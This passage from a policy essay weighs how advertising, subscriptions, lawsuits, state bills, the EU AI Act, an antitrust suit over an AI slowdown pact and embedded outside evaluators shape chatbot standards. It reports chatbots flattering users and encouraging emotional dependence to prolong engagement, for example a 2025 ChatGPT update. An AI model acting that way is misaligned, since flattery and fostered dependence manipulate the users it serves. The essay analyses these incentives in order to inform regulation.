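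Virginia's SB 796 would have gone further. It would have required operators with at least 500,000 monthly users to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and to reduce that risk, with penalties of up to $50,000 a day for violations. Legislators sent it for study instead of passing it. The state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science now recommends that chatbots limit sycophancy by default and remind users to take a break every two hours. Such a law would require much of what OpenAI and Anthropic have so far promised voluntarily.

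AI companies face a stronger threat of regulation over children than over adults. A White House order of December 2025 discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempted child safety, and several states concentrated on minors for that reason. The companies' strictest new rules also protect minors. OpenAI and Character.AI announced some of these rules before the order, so the order can't have caused those, but companies seem to have restrained themselves most where legislators were most likely to act.

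The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in August 2026. The AI Act also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. An extreme companion chatbot might break that rule, but flattery that only keeps someone chatting probably would not.

In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) compared the New York and California laws with an Australian safety code and OpenAI's own rules. They found that the Australian code had strong age limits, content blocks and accountability but could do more about unhealthy relationships with chatbots. They considered OpenAI's rules "world-leading" on such relationships but light on accountability and transparency. Outsiders therefore had few ways to hold the company to those rules.

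### Lawsuits, customers and investors

Lawsuits give companies a reason to be cautious even without new legislation. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025, and Fraser and colleagues observe that it and Character.AI strengthened their policies amid such lawsuits. States have also sued. In 2026 Florida accused OpenAI of leading consumers to believe that ChatGPT had clinical expertise, and Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a chatbot that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". Kentucky alleged that Character.AI used addictive design to hook minors. Kentucky's claim bears most directly on the conflict between engagement and standards, because it concerns the methods used to keep people talking.

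Chatbots leave a written record, so it is easier to prove what one told a user than to prove what a violent programme did to a viewer. But a plaintiff usually has to show a serious injury. Someone who falls out with a friend after a chatbot took their side has little to sue over, so the risk of damages discourages dangerous answers more than flattering ones. That risk may also discourage companies from being candid. When OpenAI published worse self-harm scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and released the model anyway, it created a document that a future plaintiff could use against it.

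Business customers and investors can also demand restraint, and both helped end OpenAI's plan for adult mode. But their interest is narrower than the public's. An investor who objects to erotica because it might embarrass the company may still welcome a chatbot that people can't stop using.

Some owners can ignore such investors. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 with a structure that gives ordinary shareholders almost no control, Fortune reported. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. This resembles the reporting line that let NBC's chief censor ignore the network's president, though on a larger scale. The structure protects a standard only as long as the people in control want to keep it, and judging by Shleifer's argument, competition can weaken that wish.

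### What advertising, subscriptions and business sales reward

How a company earns its money affects which standards are expensive to keep. Suppose a more flattering chatbot raises a free user's messages from 100 to 120 a month. If the company shows one advertisement for every ten messages and earns 2 cents per advertisement, its monthly income from that user rises from 20 to 24 cents. A subscriber who pays a flat $20 a month and also sends 20 more messages brings in no extra income and costs more to serve.

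An AI company that gives up advertising for subscriptions can still profit from flattery, because it earns more when customers stay longer. In an invented example, if 5 percent of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscription lasts 20 months and brings in $400. If flattery cuts cancellations to 4 percent, it lasts 25 months and brings in $500. A free user who stayed for 25 months instead of 20 would bring in $6 instead of $4. A subscription business therefore has little reason to prolong a conversation but a strong reason to make customers feel that they could not do without the product.

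Advertising gives AI companies a reason for some caution, because few advertisers want their name beside a conversation about suicide. When OpenAI announced its first advertisements in January 2026, it promised to keep them away from conversations about health, mental health and politics and not to show them to users under 18. Keeping advertisements away from a sensitive conversation protects the advertiser but doesn't change what the chatbot says. NBC was similarly willing to move an unhappy sponsor's commercial to another programme.

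Chatbot advertising therefore rewards longer use in almost any conversation that can carry an advertisement. It also demands caution, but that caution mainly affects where companies place advertisements, so it does not offset the reward. Excluding advertisements from topics such as depression helps somewhat, because a company then earns nothing directly from prolonging those conversations. But they may still strengthen a habit that brings the user back to talk about something more profitable.

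Only a public scandal is likely to make advertisers care about conversations in which their advertisements do not appear. Television sponsors and campaign groups could watch the programmes that the sponsors paid for. Advertisers on ChatGPT can't watch hundreds of millions of private conversations, and they won't hear complaints about flattery from users who enjoy it.

Sales to businesses create less of this conflict, because the employer who pays usually wants a task finished, and long, affectionate exchanges waste staff time. Companies that charge by the amount of text have some reason to favour wordy answers, but the customer sees the bill. Not all business customers encourage caution, however. Replika was one when it built a companion on OpenAI's technology, and its success depended on people becoming attached to the companion.

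### Competitors outside any shared code

The leading AI companies have no shared code of behaviour with a penalty like the loss of the film seal, which shut studios that defied Joseph Breen in the 1930s out of the best cinemas. An AI company can drop its rule against flattery without losing access to anything, unless the change breaks a law or a customer or supplier objects.

Even a strict code among the largest companies would leave out many competitors. Companion apps sell the attachment that a general-purpose chatbot's rules may discourage. If they use another company's model, that company can cut them off, as OpenAI did in 2021. Developers of open-weight models lack this control because they publish the numerical settings that a model learned in training. Anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, retrain it and sell the result, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded.

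OpenAI's checks stopped El and Zou from training GPT-4o mini to win elections, but nobody had to approve the same training of the open models Qwen and Llama. A company that wanted a more persuasive or affectionate chatbot could also train an open model. It would then compete with OpenAI without being bound by OpenAI's standards, roughly as HBO did with the networks. Unlike HBO, it wouldn't need to build a satellite service to enter the market.

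App stores and payment firms come closest to the position film studios held when they owned cinemas. Card companies helped to make the image site Civitai block deepfakes of real people. Apple and Google control the main app stores for phones, so together they could require companion apps to pass a safety test. But Grok rose into the top ten of Apple's ranking during its scandal over sexualised images, and people can reach most chatbots through a web browser. The app stores' owners also have their own chatbots or commissions to protect. These companies have not used their power to enforce a general standard on flattery or dependence.

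### The 2026 dispute over an agreement to slow down

AI companies could try to bind each other by agreement, as broadcasters did. In September 2026, four of them faced a lawsuit over something similar. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) quotes his warning that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives," could worsen the dangers. Amodei wanted the government to mediate safety talks between companies, or at least to permit them through a narrow antitrust waiver.

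The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, responded favourably the same day. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The day after that, his policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. As Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, four subscribers based a lawsuit on these statements. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September, they allege that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly. Their complaint contains no leaked documents and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

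The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They do not dispute a company's right to slow down alone. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They also do not object to companies asking Congress or a federal agency for rules (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

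The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs treat the statement as an early step towards collusion, but it also describes the position of each broadcaster in the two-firm game. Arthur Taylor of CBS had the same worry about television violence in 1974.

The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement and did not merely express similar opinions. Altman's refusal to wait could support either reading, since he may have meant that OpenAI would coordinate without permission, or that it would act alone and so would not need permission.

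The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) on whether such cooperation needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One expert thought a standards body could deal with safety under existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber didn't publish a count of the answers or identify who gave each one, so the survey shows the range of views better than how many experts held each.

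Evan Miller, a lawyer, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Television offers some support for this, since the Justice Department eventually advised the networks that they could cooperate on limiting violence without an antitrust exemption.

Officials in Washington were less sympathetic to the request for an antitrust exemption, although some senators had tried to add one to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging",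 meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but still propose a way to hold safety talks.

The dispute raises a legal problem similar to the one in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters*. In both, competitors could say that a joint limit served the public, while opponents said it deprived customers of something they would otherwise have had. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, but the Court rejected that defence. Judge Greene took the same view of the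 broadcasters' limits in 1982.

Broadcasters had written limits on advertising time, staff who checked them and a penalty for breaking them. The AI companies had made public statements about the pace of development, with no comparable means of enforcing them. The Justice Department had challenged only the broadcasters' advertising rules, but when the broadcasters settled, they abandoned their programme standards along with the advertising limits. The AI case did not concern how a chatbot should treat its users, but a lawsuit about pace could likewise make companies reluctant to discuss a common rule on sycophancy.

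AI companies might reduce the risk by agreeing only on how to measure behavior such as flattery. Each company could use the same test, publish its score and decide for itself what score was acceptable. Customers could then compare products, and no company would have promised to withhold a feature. This would do less than a binding rule, but others would notice more easily when a standard slipped, and in the two-firm game quick detection made restraint easier to sustain.

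### Published tests and embedded assessors

Anyone with a stopwatch could check the broadcasters' limit on commercials, but checking whether a chatbot encourages dependence requires thousands of conversations and a decision about what counts as encouragement. OpenAI publishes some scores, but it chooses the tests, changes them between models and left sycophancy out of its August 2026 system card. JCOTS found a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting for commercial chatbots. Without these, outsiders can't easily contradict a company that says it is meeting its standard.

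In late 2026 the two largest specialist AI companies agreed to give some outside evaluators access. Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would match a commitment by Anthropic on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

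Competition seems to have raised a standard here. One company offered to accept more scrutiny, and its main competitor promised the same almost immediately. Both wanted to win over regulators and business customers, who have reason to value an outside check. Ordinary users may never hear of METR, so the companies had little engagement to lose.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but bank regulators have legal powers and METR has none. An assessor that found a model encouraged dependence could publish the finding but could not delay the model's release. METR is best known for studying what AI systems can do on their own, and neither announcement focused mainly on flattery. The assessors may therefore improve the evidence on other dangers much more than on the ones that competition for engagement creates.

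METR, which has a presence at both companies, could still report whether they were diverging in how their chatbots treat users, if both let it run the same tests. The companies' own system cards can't show this. A company might agree more readily if it expected to do well, so a refusal would be some evidence that it expected to do badly.

### What the public can see and do

The Catholic boycott of 1934 worked partly because a bishop could name a film and tell people not to see it. Each person has different conversations with ChatGPT, so nobody can single one out in the same way. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flattering was an exception, because users posted its replies online. Harm is much harder to organise against when people do not recognise it or do not want to publish it.

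The public generally favours regulation. JCOTS cites a 2026 Ipsos survey in which 60 percent of Americans wanted the government to ensure that AI output does not cause harm. But the people who feel most strongly about a particular chatbot may want the opposite of what a regulator wants, as GPT-4o's admirers did. A company that listened only to its most engaged users would probably hear more demands for a warmer chatbot than for a more restrained one.

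Clinicians, parents and teachers can supply evidence that usage figures don't capture. In an American Psychological Association survey, 35 percent of psychologists said that patients had used chatbots as an additional mental health professional. JCOTS proposes that companies give users a clear way to report harmful interactions, and that Virginia's mental health services collect data on crises linked to digital products. Such reports are a poor measure of how common a problem is, but they could alert regulators to a new one before it reaches court.

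### The arguments over regulation

Opponents of regulation can point out that the evidence of harm is still thin. JCOTS concedes that little research establishes a population-level causal link between chatbots' design and emotional harm. Fraser and colleagues add that companions often complement human relationships and can support people through stress or loss. A strict law could deprive people of this support in order to protect a smaller number who do not benefit from it. Age checks may also force companies to collect more data about the children the checks are meant to protect.

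A second worry is that regulation helps the companies that ask for it. Amodei announced Anthropic's legislative proposal on testing advanced models in an essay. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that his warnings conveniently crush his competitors. The investor David Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Rules that require lawyers and laboratories do burden small companies more. SB 796 partly addressed this by exempting operators with fewer than 500,000 monthly users, though this also exempts a small companion app with very dependent customers.

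Free speech is a harder objection. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, and users may have their own right to receive it. The Hays Code and the networks' avoidance of political drama show how easily rules against harm can become rules against unpopular subjects. JCOTS tries to avoid this by proposing rules on design instead of content, such as break reminders and a ban on making it harder to leave a chat than to stay. Limits on flattery are less clearly about design, since a court might decide that praise is speech.

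JCOTS bases its case for acting now largely on the history of social media. It concludes that voluntary commitments there were largely ineffective, that scientific evidence alone could not produce timely policy, and that a lack of public data delayed intervention. Economics also supports legislation. If only one company keeps a costly rule, it may lose customers, but a law can impose the rule on its competitors too, without an agreement that an antitrust court could strike down. Enforcement against anonymous or foreign services would be imperfect, and it could not reach an open-weight model on someone's own computer.

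Suspicion of self-interest is a better argument against an antitrust exemption than against legislation. An exemption would let the companies write the terms themselves, whereas legislators can reject or change what Anthropic proposes. Mandatory reporting also has a stronger case than most restrictions on what chatbots may say, because it raises fewer free-speech problems and would provide some of the evidence that both sides lack.

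Fraser and colleagues want to go further and give companies that make AI companions a general duty of care towards their users. This could cover new forms of manipulation that a list of banned features would miss, but a company might not know what the duty required until a court ruled. JCOTS prefers specific rules, and asks for a review, after one year, of what companies have reported and whether the information was useful.
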